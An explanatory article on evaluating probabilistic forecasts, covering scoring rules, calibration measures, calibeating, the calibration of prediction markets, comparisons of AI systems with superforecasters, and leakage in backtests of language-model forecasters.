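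For the forecast of 23°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, the CRPS is about 1.2°C if the high is 25°C, compared with 2°C for a point forecast of 23°C. If the high is exactly 23°C, the distribution scores 0.5°C and the point forecast scores 0. Over many days on which the spread is right, the distribution averages about 1.1°C and the point forecast 1.6°C.

Siegert applied the CRPS to an American ensemble's forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009. The ensemble scored 0.138°C, compared with 0.22°C for the base rate and 0.18°C for a forecast based on the previous summer. Its advantage over the base rate was larger because temperatures were rising, which made the long-run base rate easy to beat. A reported gain in skill is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark.

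### The calibration slope

The calibration slope summarises much of a reliability diagram in one number. The analyst converts each forecast p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on them:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

P is the estimated frequency of events given the forecast p, and b is the slope. If a is 0 and b is 1, P equals p and the forecasts are calibrated. If a is still 0 but the slope is 0.5, the real odds are the square root of the stated odds. Events given a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) then happen 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), so the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 2, the real odds are the square of the stated odds. Events given a 70% chance then happen about 84% of the time, so the forecasts are too close to 50%.

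The fitted equation can also correct later forecasts. Siegert mentions logistic regression as a way to recalibrate without the overfitting that comes from relabelling many small groups.

A slope of 1 does not prove that forecasts are calibrated. They may all be too high or too low, which affects the intercept a instead of the slope b, or overconfidence in one range may offset underconfidence in another. The slope also doesn't measure resolution. It can't be estimated for Ben, because his forecast never changes. Clara's 0% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst would first have to replace it with something like 1%, and the slope would depend on that choice.

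### Flat histograms

For forecasts of quantities, analysts often check calibration with the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. For example, if the forecast for a day's high is a normal distribution with a mean of 23°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, a high of 25°C has a PIT value of 0.84. If the forecasts are ideal, 10% of outcomes should fall in the bottom tenth of their forecast distributions, 10% in the next tenth, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat.

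The shape of an uneven histogram suggests how the forecasts are miscalibrated. A U shape usually means that the distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes land at the ends. If a forecaster's standard deviation is half what it should be, about 41% of outcomes will fall outside the central 90% range. A hump in the middle means the distributions are too wide, and a slope from one side to the other means they are biased. For ensemble forecasts, meteorologists interpret a histogram of the outcome's rank among the ensemble members in the same way.

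Gneiting and colleagues show that a flat histogram can be very misleading. Their simulation compares four forecasters over 10,000 draws, using the earlier example in which the outcome comes from N(μ, 1). Among them are the ideal forecaster, who observes μ; the base-rate forecaster, who always gives the wider N(0, 2); and the unfocused forecaster, who observes μ but gives an equal mixture of the right distribution and one shifted up or down by one unit.

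The remaining forecaster, from an example by Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. The first student's distributions are half a unit too high, the second's are half a unit too low, and the third's are correctly centred but too wide.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of that range | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
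| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Base rate | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four histograms were nearly flat, even though every forecast from Hamill's forecaster was wrong. Outcomes tend to fall low in the distributions of the student who forecasts too high, high in those of the student who forecasts too low, and near the middle of the distributions that are too wide, so the errors almost cancel in the combined histogram. A separate histogram for each student would have been visibly uneven.

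A further check compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the overall distribution of outcomes. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster fail it, but the base-rate forecaster passes. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both rank the ideal forecaster first.

Tsyplakov gives a more extreme example, a series in which a rule scrambles each number and adds a little noise to produce the next. The series looks random, so a forecaster who gives the same wide bell curve every time would pass the usual PIT tests, though someone who knew the rule could predict each number closely. The tests can't show what a forecaster has missed unless the analyst already suspects the pattern, but comparing scores would favour the better forecaster straight away.

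A forecast can score well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) trained models on proper scores and found clear signs of bias or overconfidence in the probability integral transform (PIT) histograms. They attribute this to the scores favouring sharpness over calibration.

Their own results suggest otherwise. When they replaced the proper score with an objective that rewards calibration directly, the average calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.273 and the CRPS got worse. They also used a different model for that objective, so the change of objective may not be the only cause. Still, a proper score guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, not that a model with limited data will find it.

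### What is wrong with binned calibration error?

Many computer models give probabilities such as 63.27% and seldom repeat one exactly, so analysts usually draw a reliability diagram by grouping forecasts into bins, such as 60–70%. They then compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Clara's gaps are both 10 percentage points, so her error is 0.10. Anna and Ben each have an error of zero.

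The result can depend heavily on how the forecasts are binned. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and found that dividing the probability scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced drastically different diagrams. Errors can also cancel within a bin if some forecasts are too high and others too low. Siegert explains that the components of the Brier score also no longer sum to the full score, because binning replaces each forecast with the average of its bin.

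Small bins create apparent errors too. If a bin holds ten forecasts of 70%, and each event really does have a 70% chance of happening, the observed frequency will still miss 70% by about 11 points on average. A model with fewer forecasts can therefore look worse calibrated than an equally good model with more.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to set the bins. They assume that events given higher probabilities happen at least as often as events given lower ones, and merge neighbouring bins wherever the observed frequencies violate this. Suppose events given probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% happen 10%, 50%, 40% and 90% of the time, with equally many events in each bin. The frequency falls between the second and third bins, so the method merges them and gives both a frequency of 45%. The sequence 10%, 45%, 45%, 90% never falls, so the merging stops.

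Isotonic regression groups forecasts without anyone having to choose the number of bins, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same reliability diagram. In Niamey, it put all ECMWF forecasts from about 17% to 38% in one group, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and those from about 40% to 81% in another, where it rained 48% of the time. Statisticians had long used isotonic regression to recalibrate forecasts, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers (2023)* describes its use in reliability diagrams as recent.

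The method still needs a lot of data. Halving the error in the curve takes about eight times as many forecasts when nearly every forecast is different, compared with four times as many when forecasters use only a few round numbers.

Calibration error also gives forecasters a reason to hide what they know. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly never gives the same number twice. Without binning, each forecast is therefore compared only with its own outcome, and the measured error is at least 1/3. But a forecaster who says 50% every time has an error close to zero in a large sample.

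Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure known before theirs, a forecaster could replace each forecast with the average of all their forecasts and never score worse.

Their remedy divides the forecasts into two bins: those below a random cut-off between 0 and 1, and those at or above it. The differences between forecast and outcome are added up within each bin, and the two totals are squared and summed. Dividing that sum by the square of the number of forecasts, then averaging over all possible cut-offs, gives the measure. For Clara, the totals are −5 and +5 whenever the cut-off separates 0% from 60%, which happens 60% of the time, so the measure is 0.6 × (25 + 25)/100², or 0.003.

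This works because the variances of independent outcomes add up. One part of the expected error is zero if the forecasts are the true probabilities. The other part comes from chance and is the same whatever the forecaster says, so lying can't lower the expected error. But someone who always states the average of the true probabilities can tie with an honest expert on a fixed set of events, so even this measure barely rewards resolution.

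For forecasts made one after another, with each outcome known before the next forecast, Hartline and colleagues cite only measures that are approximately truthful. One difficulty is that a measure designed to protect every user can lose its truthfulness. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures (2025)* discusses one such measure, U-calibration, which takes the worst result over all proper scoring rules. An honest forecaster does best in expectation under each rule separately, but not necessarily when the worst result across the rules is what counts. On some sequences, an honest forecaster's error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while a dishonest forecaster's error stays bounded.

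### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Their forecaster sees only past forecasts and outcomes, and is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days.

To guarantee calibration against an adversary, a forecaster has to choose forecasts at random. Suppose the adversary controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster whose numbers are predictable will be miscalibrated, because it will always rain after forecasts below 50% and never after forecasts of 50% or more. If the forecaster instead picks randomly between two numbers, the adversary may know the probability of each but must choose the weather before seeing which one is picked.

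For example, suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and on less than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster chooses at random between 40% and 50%. If today is wet, saying 50% would improve the record and saying 40% would make it worse. If today is dry, the reverse is true. With the right odds, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel whether or not it rains, and a finer grid of forecasts makes the remaining error as small as the forecaster likes. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster only corrects the past record and predicts nothing about today.

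Foster and Vohra's later paper gives a short proof from game theory. It treats forecasting as a contest in which nature tries to make the forecaster look miscalibrated. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could stay calibrated by repeating them, rounded to the nearest permitted number. The minimax theorem implies that a player who can randomise is at no disadvantage going first in such a contest. The forecaster must therefore have a random method to stay calibrated without the announcement.

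Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If two dry days always alternate with two wet days, a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. It fails a check of the days that follow two dry ones, since those are always wet. But a more elaborate random method can pass any list of checks that a computer could run, including that one.

Foster and Vohra also describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni that applies to tests in general. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and has a 95% chance of passing anyone who states the true probabilities. Then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with at least 95% probability, whatever the weather turns out to be.

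These results concern a forecaster who faces a test alone. Cheating is much harder when forecasters are compared on the same events. In an example from Foster and Hart's *Calibeating*, wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster says 50% every day, and another says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score instead of calibration alone. They also think that good calibration among well-known forecasters is unsurprising, though they don't suggest that these forecasters deliberately balance their past errors.

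Calibration still matters to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were miscalibrated. The staff who ordered stock had learned to buy more than the forecast amounts. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the staff stopped adjusting.

### Calibeating

A forecaster who runs one of these random methods has to ignore any real knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart therefore asked whether forecasters could become calibrated without losing their expertise. Their solution, "calibeating", aims to beat an existing forecaster's Brier score by its full reliability term.

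Suppose a rival knows nothing about the weather but hears Clara's forecast each morning. Whenever Clara says 60%, the rival gives the frequency of rain on all the earlier days when Clara said 60%, and does the same for 0%. If the pattern of the first 100 days continues, the rival will soon say about 50% and 10%. Clara's average score will stay at 0.18 while the rival's approaches 0.17. The rival uses only past days, so the forecasts are made without hindsight. Foster and Hart prove that the method works for any sequence of weather and forecasts, even one chosen by an adversary.

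The rival loses a little while learning what Clara's numbers mean. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the Brier score this total loss grows in proportion to the number of different probabilities Clara uses times the logarithm of the number of days. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. If Clara used a new number every day, the rival would learn nothing, so rounding the forecasts first helps.

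The rival can also follow many forecasters at once and do nearly as well as the best of them after correction. The extra loss grows only with the logarithm of their number, so it is three times as high for 1,000 forecasters as for ten. The simple method does not guarantee that the rival is calibrated, so another rival could beat the first. For yes-or-no events, Chen and colleagues give the first method that is calibrated and still learns at the best possible rate.

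These scores may not reflect a user's own costs. Suppose protection against rain costs 5 and unprotected damage costs 100, so protection is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 5%. Someone who trusts Clara will go without protection on the days she gives 0%. It rains on a tenth of those days, so their average loss on them is 10, instead of the 5 they would have spent on protection. Someone who needs protection only above 20% makes the same decisions with Clara's forecasts as with Anna's, so they lose nothing by using Clara's.

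Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that when people act on calibrated forecasts, no other fixed response to each stated probability would, in hindsight, have served them better. This holds for any bounded gains and losses.

Calibeating under the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating under other proper scores. Even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, a rival can match the original forecaster under the Brier score and do worse under another proper score, because the value of separating two groups of days depends on the user's threshold, as it did with the barometer. To do at least as well for every user, the rival must sort the days by both sets of forecasts together and match the score that this finer sorting makes possible.

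## How well calibrated are prediction markets and AI forecasters?

Reading a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance assumes that the market is calibrated. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) tested this assumption on 292 million trades in 327,000 yes-or-no contracts from two large exchanges: Kalshi, which is federally regulated in the United States, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. For each topic and lead time, Le estimated the calibration slope, which is above 1 when prices are too close to 50 cents.

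On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 more than a month before. At a slope of 1.32, an event priced at 70 cents happens about 75% of the time. The slopes varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
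| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

By these figures, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it settles has about an 83% chance of paying out. A sports contract at the same price has about an 81% chance when it is more than a month from settling, and roughly a 70% chance in the last week. A weather contract at 70 cents in its last hour has only about a 64% chance.

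These conversions use the slope alone and assume that prices are not consistently too high or too low. *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports evidence against that assumption. A team led by Michael Gilead analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Kalshi, Polymarket and two forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus. The probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on average, but they were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Applying the political slope to a 70-cent contract on a war would therefore raise the estimate above 70%, when 70% is probably already too high.

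Le suggests that political prices stay near 50 cents because committed supporters of each side place large bets that cancel out. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. But Polymarket showed no clear difference by trade size, and the data do not identify the traders, so this explanation remains a guess. For weather markets, Le suggests that traders overreact to the latest meteorological forecast.

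Markets can rank quite differently on accuracy than on calibration. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, examined daily prices in 188,509 settled Polymarket markets. The overall calibration slope was 1.112, which means that a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 72%. The thesis measures accuracy with the Brier skill score, the proportion by which forecasts improve on the Brier score of a simple benchmark, usually the base rate. The overall skill score was 0.398. Politics scored highest, at 0.565, and sports lowest, at 0.264.

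Yet Le found that political prices were the worst calibrated of the three subjects compared on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.31, while sports prices had a slope of 1.08. The two results are compatible because political traders may distinguish likely from unlikely outcomes well but price them too cautiously, as Dev did with the wet and dry days, while sports traders may give the right probabilities for games that are hard to predict.

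### Many trades, few outcomes

Every trade in a contract settles on the same outcome, so millions of trades provide far fewer independent tests, as do daily forecasts of a single election. Separate contracts can also depend on the same event. Kalshi's Electoral College contracts had some of the highest slopes in politics, from 1.53 to 2.87, but they all depended on the 2024 presidential election. When Le resampled whole contracts instead of individual trades, the 95% interval for the trade-size effect on Kalshi widened from 0.29–0.75 to 0.13–1.29. *The Price is (Almost) Right* resamples whole events, each of which may cover many related markets. The general finding that prices were too close to 50 cents held, but the results for two ranges of lead time were no longer statistically significant.

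The largest slopes may also be overstated, because they imply a profit that traders should compete away. If political favourites priced at 70 cents a week before settlement really won 83% of the time, buying them would earn nearly a fifth on average, before fees. Traders may have failed to compete that profit away, but a few elections in which favourites happened to do well would produce the same figures.

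The choice of contracts also affects the results. Exchanges probably list few ordinary games more than a month ahead, so most sports trades that early are likely to be on championships and other season-long questions. The rise in the sports slope to 1.74 may therefore come from comparing different kinds of bet, and be little evidence of how the price of any one contract changes.

Combining contracts within a subject can be just as misleading. One to three hours before closing, Kalshi's political contracts together had a slope of 0.93, which looks almost ideal, but the slope was 1.81 for Electoral College contracts and −0.14 for contracts about the Biden administration. A negative slope means that events with higher prices happened less often. Le attributes the negative slope to thin trading and stale prices during the change of administration.

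In a thinly traded market, the latest price may predate important news, and one buyer can move it a lot. Le left out contracts with fewer than ten trades, but ten trades over several months can still leave a price out of date for weeks. The Princeton thesis is more exposed to this problem because it uses daily prices, which give a quiet market as much weight per day as a busy one.

Another bias arises because some questions can settle early in only one way. Imagine 100 questions about whether various events will happen by 2030, each correctly given a 30% chance. By 2026, 15 of the events have happened and those questions have settled as "yes", while the other 85 are still open. An analyst who looks only at settled questions will find that events given a 30% chance happened every time.

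*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for reputation instead of money. Only 35 of 2,018 settled questions had been due to settle after the researchers collected the data. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points, which is larger than many of the calibration errors researchers hope to detect.

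### The last ten minutes of a game

Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied about 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of individual basketball, baseball and hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices were very well calibrated from 240 to 30 minutes before the market closed. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope was 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey contracts that traded at 10 to 40 cents in that period almost never paid out.

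Le's slope of 1.10 for the last hour of sports trading combines the final ten minutes with the fifty before them, so it would not show this pattern even if the earlier data contained it. Moshrefi suggests that the pattern arises because people holding losing bets overpay for insurance on the other side. Alternatively, informed traders may withdraw near the end, or inexperienced ones may arrive.

But the pattern could appear even if every price was correct at the time. Moshrefi counts backwards from the end of the game, and nobody knew when that would be when the trades took place. Suppose a hockey team is one goal down with five minutes to play. If it loses, the trades from that moment fall within the last ten minutes. If it equalises, the game goes to overtime, and the same trades will usually be more than ten minutes from the end. The last ten minutes therefore contain very few comebacks,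 so a trailing team's contract traded in that period will nearly always lose. Grouping trades by the time left on the game clock, which traders can see, would show how much of the pattern remains.

Moshrefi also studied parlays, single bets that pay only if several teams all win. If the games are independent, a fair price is the product of the individual prices. Parlays on two to four games typically cost almost that amount, while those on eight cost 7% more and those on eleven cost 31% more. Parlays priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time. The markup is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, because bets on few games should be common at that price and they carried almost no markup. Chance may account for some of the shortfall, since the 12,639 parlays came from 15 days and must often have included the same games.

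### AI systems and superforecasters

The best-known comparisons of AI and human forecasters measure accuracy. One of them, ForecastBench, tests AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to review their reasoning.

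For Cassi, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is small enough to reject equal accuracy, but the test could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

Half the questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the other half are generated from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table for the data questions. These questions suit computers because answering them well often starts with looking up a long record and calculating a base rate. Cassi had also become the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

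Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. They normally discuss questions in teams, which were more accurate than individuals in earlier experiments. The company also doubts that the market questions are so different from the data questions. One market question, for example, was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

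The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that its results fit AI matching superforecasters better than AI surpassing them. The benchmark therefore supports a claim about individual superforecasters making one set of forecasts, but provides little evidence about a team that can argue and revise its forecasts.

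Good Judgment also offers weaker evidence. It cites a Financial Times test of interest-rate forecasts in which an AI system only equalled the market, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. For example, they kept their forecast of an American rate cut in September 2025 at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. But a single correct forecast cannot show that 100% confidence was justified, and a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.006 worse.

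### Did anyone beat the market?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, so a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entrants with enough settled market questions did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

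Matching the market was a little harder than copying the prices entrants saw, because those prices were from ten days before the forecasts were due and the benchmark compares their forecasts with prices on the due date. On questions with both prices, the later ones had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier ones 0.0843 (lower is better). An entrant could therefore have forecast better than the prices it saw without beating the market.

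Two entrants came close. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the due-date price (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Each result would be significant as a single test. Dominus argues that judging each on its own is fair because other people had already picked them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi, which people picked out for its high scores on much of the same data.

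A separate experiment by the benchmark's organisers gives a clearer idea of how much entrants gained from the market prices. They ran their own basic models with and without the price. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50, the models scored a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so on average the models' own judgement made the market's good forecast slightly worse.

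A system that copies political market prices a month before the outcome will also copy any calibration errors in them, such as a tendency to stay too close to 50 cents. Its accuracy might match the market's exactly, but its forecasts would not provide an independent check on the market's probabilities.

### Bots and professionals on the same questions

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season, so the human baseline is current. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

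The professionals led the bots by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. For the spring tournament, which had 297 scored questions, Metaculus gave a 95% interval from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Most of the gap has gone, although the professionals may still have a small advantage.

Individual rankings favoured the professionals more. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the summer tournament, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to the bot team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

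AI systems also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, on 20 August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Most of these systems are specialised products, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

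### Are language models calibrated?

Direct tests of calibration have found worse results, though they cover older and simpler systems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi. The best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.5, had an expected calibration error of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had an error of 39.5 points, although it picked the right answer about as often as the others.

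The events in that test happened 40% of the time, so a constant forecast of 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that score, by about 6%. GPT-5.2 scored about 0.43, worse than always forecasting 50%. A model can therefore be competitive at choosing between "yes" and "no" while its probabilities are nearly useless. Recalibration could correct some of the error in those probabilities.

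*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three language models gave probabilities on Metaculus questions that were too high by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Events that a model gave about a 50% chance usually happened less than half the time. All three models were more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, but considerably less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users.

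### When more capable models forecast worse

A forecaster that is accurate on yes-or-no questions can also make errors when it gives a full distribution. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models for five percentiles of future quantities, such as the 90th percentile, which the outcome should exceed one time in ten. They scored the resulting distributions with the CRPS and calculated the rank correlation between forecast quality and a general index of each model's capability. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to forecast better.

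One set of questions was about simulated games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, so no model could have read about the outcomes. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest lead time but −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, measured by Brier score, the correlation was +0.45.

Merrill and colleagues traced the reversal to quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. In simulated epidemics, where cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced them, the correlation was −0.62. When growth was linear before a similar drop, it was +0.61. The more capable models were better at spotting exponential growth and projected it further. Their 90th percentiles were often far above the outcome, while their 10th percentiles changed little.

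Scores on a yes-or-no question can fail to show that a forecaster's upper estimate is far too high. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, but one puts the 90th percentile at 5,000 and the other at 500,000. If there are 800 cases, both have a Brier score of 0.36. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile above the actual number of cases is a tenth of the difference, which is 420 for the first forecaster and 49,920 for the second.

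The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen episodes in which they already knew the growth trend had broken. Even a calibrated forecaster's predictions would look too high on such a selection, because it leaves out the cases in which growth continued.

Measles is a fairer test. Merrill and colleagues used every American season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, 1,339 series in all. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. The CRPS rewards sharpness as well as calibration, so these correlations alone do not prove that the capable models were miscalibrated. However, most of the change again came from the 90th percentile.

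Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. For COVID-19, giving the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation it made no difference, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, giving median forecasts about seven million times too high.

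Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the study, and newer ones may do better. Most of the tests outside the game also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. More reasoning may not help, though, because the reversal in the game was stronger (−0.56) among models that reasoned by default. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill works, planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. These would give the same test to the systems that have caught up with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions.

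## How can a forecast be told from a memory of the outcome?

Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench use questions about future events, so researchers may wait months to score a new system. Forecasts of past events can be scored at once, but the forecaster may already know what happened. People have the same difficulty. Once they know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

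Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. For the rest, Fischhoff added a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. He gave each of four groups a different outcome, so three of them read a false ending.

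In one group of students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Readers who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

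Some increase may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has reason to think they were stronger than the account suggested. Fischhoff's second experiment therefore asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, about 85% of the original effect. In a third experiment, students who knew an ending tried to guess the answers of others who didn't, and the increase was 8.7 points.

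Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists another failed attempt from 2024. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence of the bias from many other experiments and real-world settings, and says that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but these short stories about strangers may be a weak way to produce it.

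### How answers leak into a backtest

In a backtest, researchers ask a language model to forecast a past event as it would have on some earlier date. Leakage is information about the outcome that was recorded after that date but reaches the supposed forecast. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, mentions a model that listed COVID-19 as a risk when analysing earnings calls from 2019.

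The model in that example must have picked up the pandemic from its training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data end, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn that it is only a rough guide (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025). They asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year, and it gave none. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. The only firm limit is the model's release date, and even that fails if the developer later adds recent facts to the model's standing instructions.

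A question's inclusion in a backtest can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the question can already be settled in 2035, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only because she had died. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% of those in another had this flaw. Calibration figures are biased for the same reason when some questions can settle early in only one way. Researchers can avoid the flaw by using only questions for which they could by now have confirmed either answer.

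Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event have a related fault, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers, which pick up superficial patterns in the wording, answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

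Many AI forecasters also search the web, and researchers usually try to keep later news out with the search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on nearly 400 Metaculus questions, with about 100 pages for each and the filter set to the day the question opened. On Google, 71% of the questions still had at least one page with major later information, and 41% had a page that gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

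Some of these pages had changed since publication. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text did not reveal the outcome, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had wrong dates. A page can also reveal the outcome by what it omits. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war by 2024, which showed that the answer to a question about whether there would be one was no.

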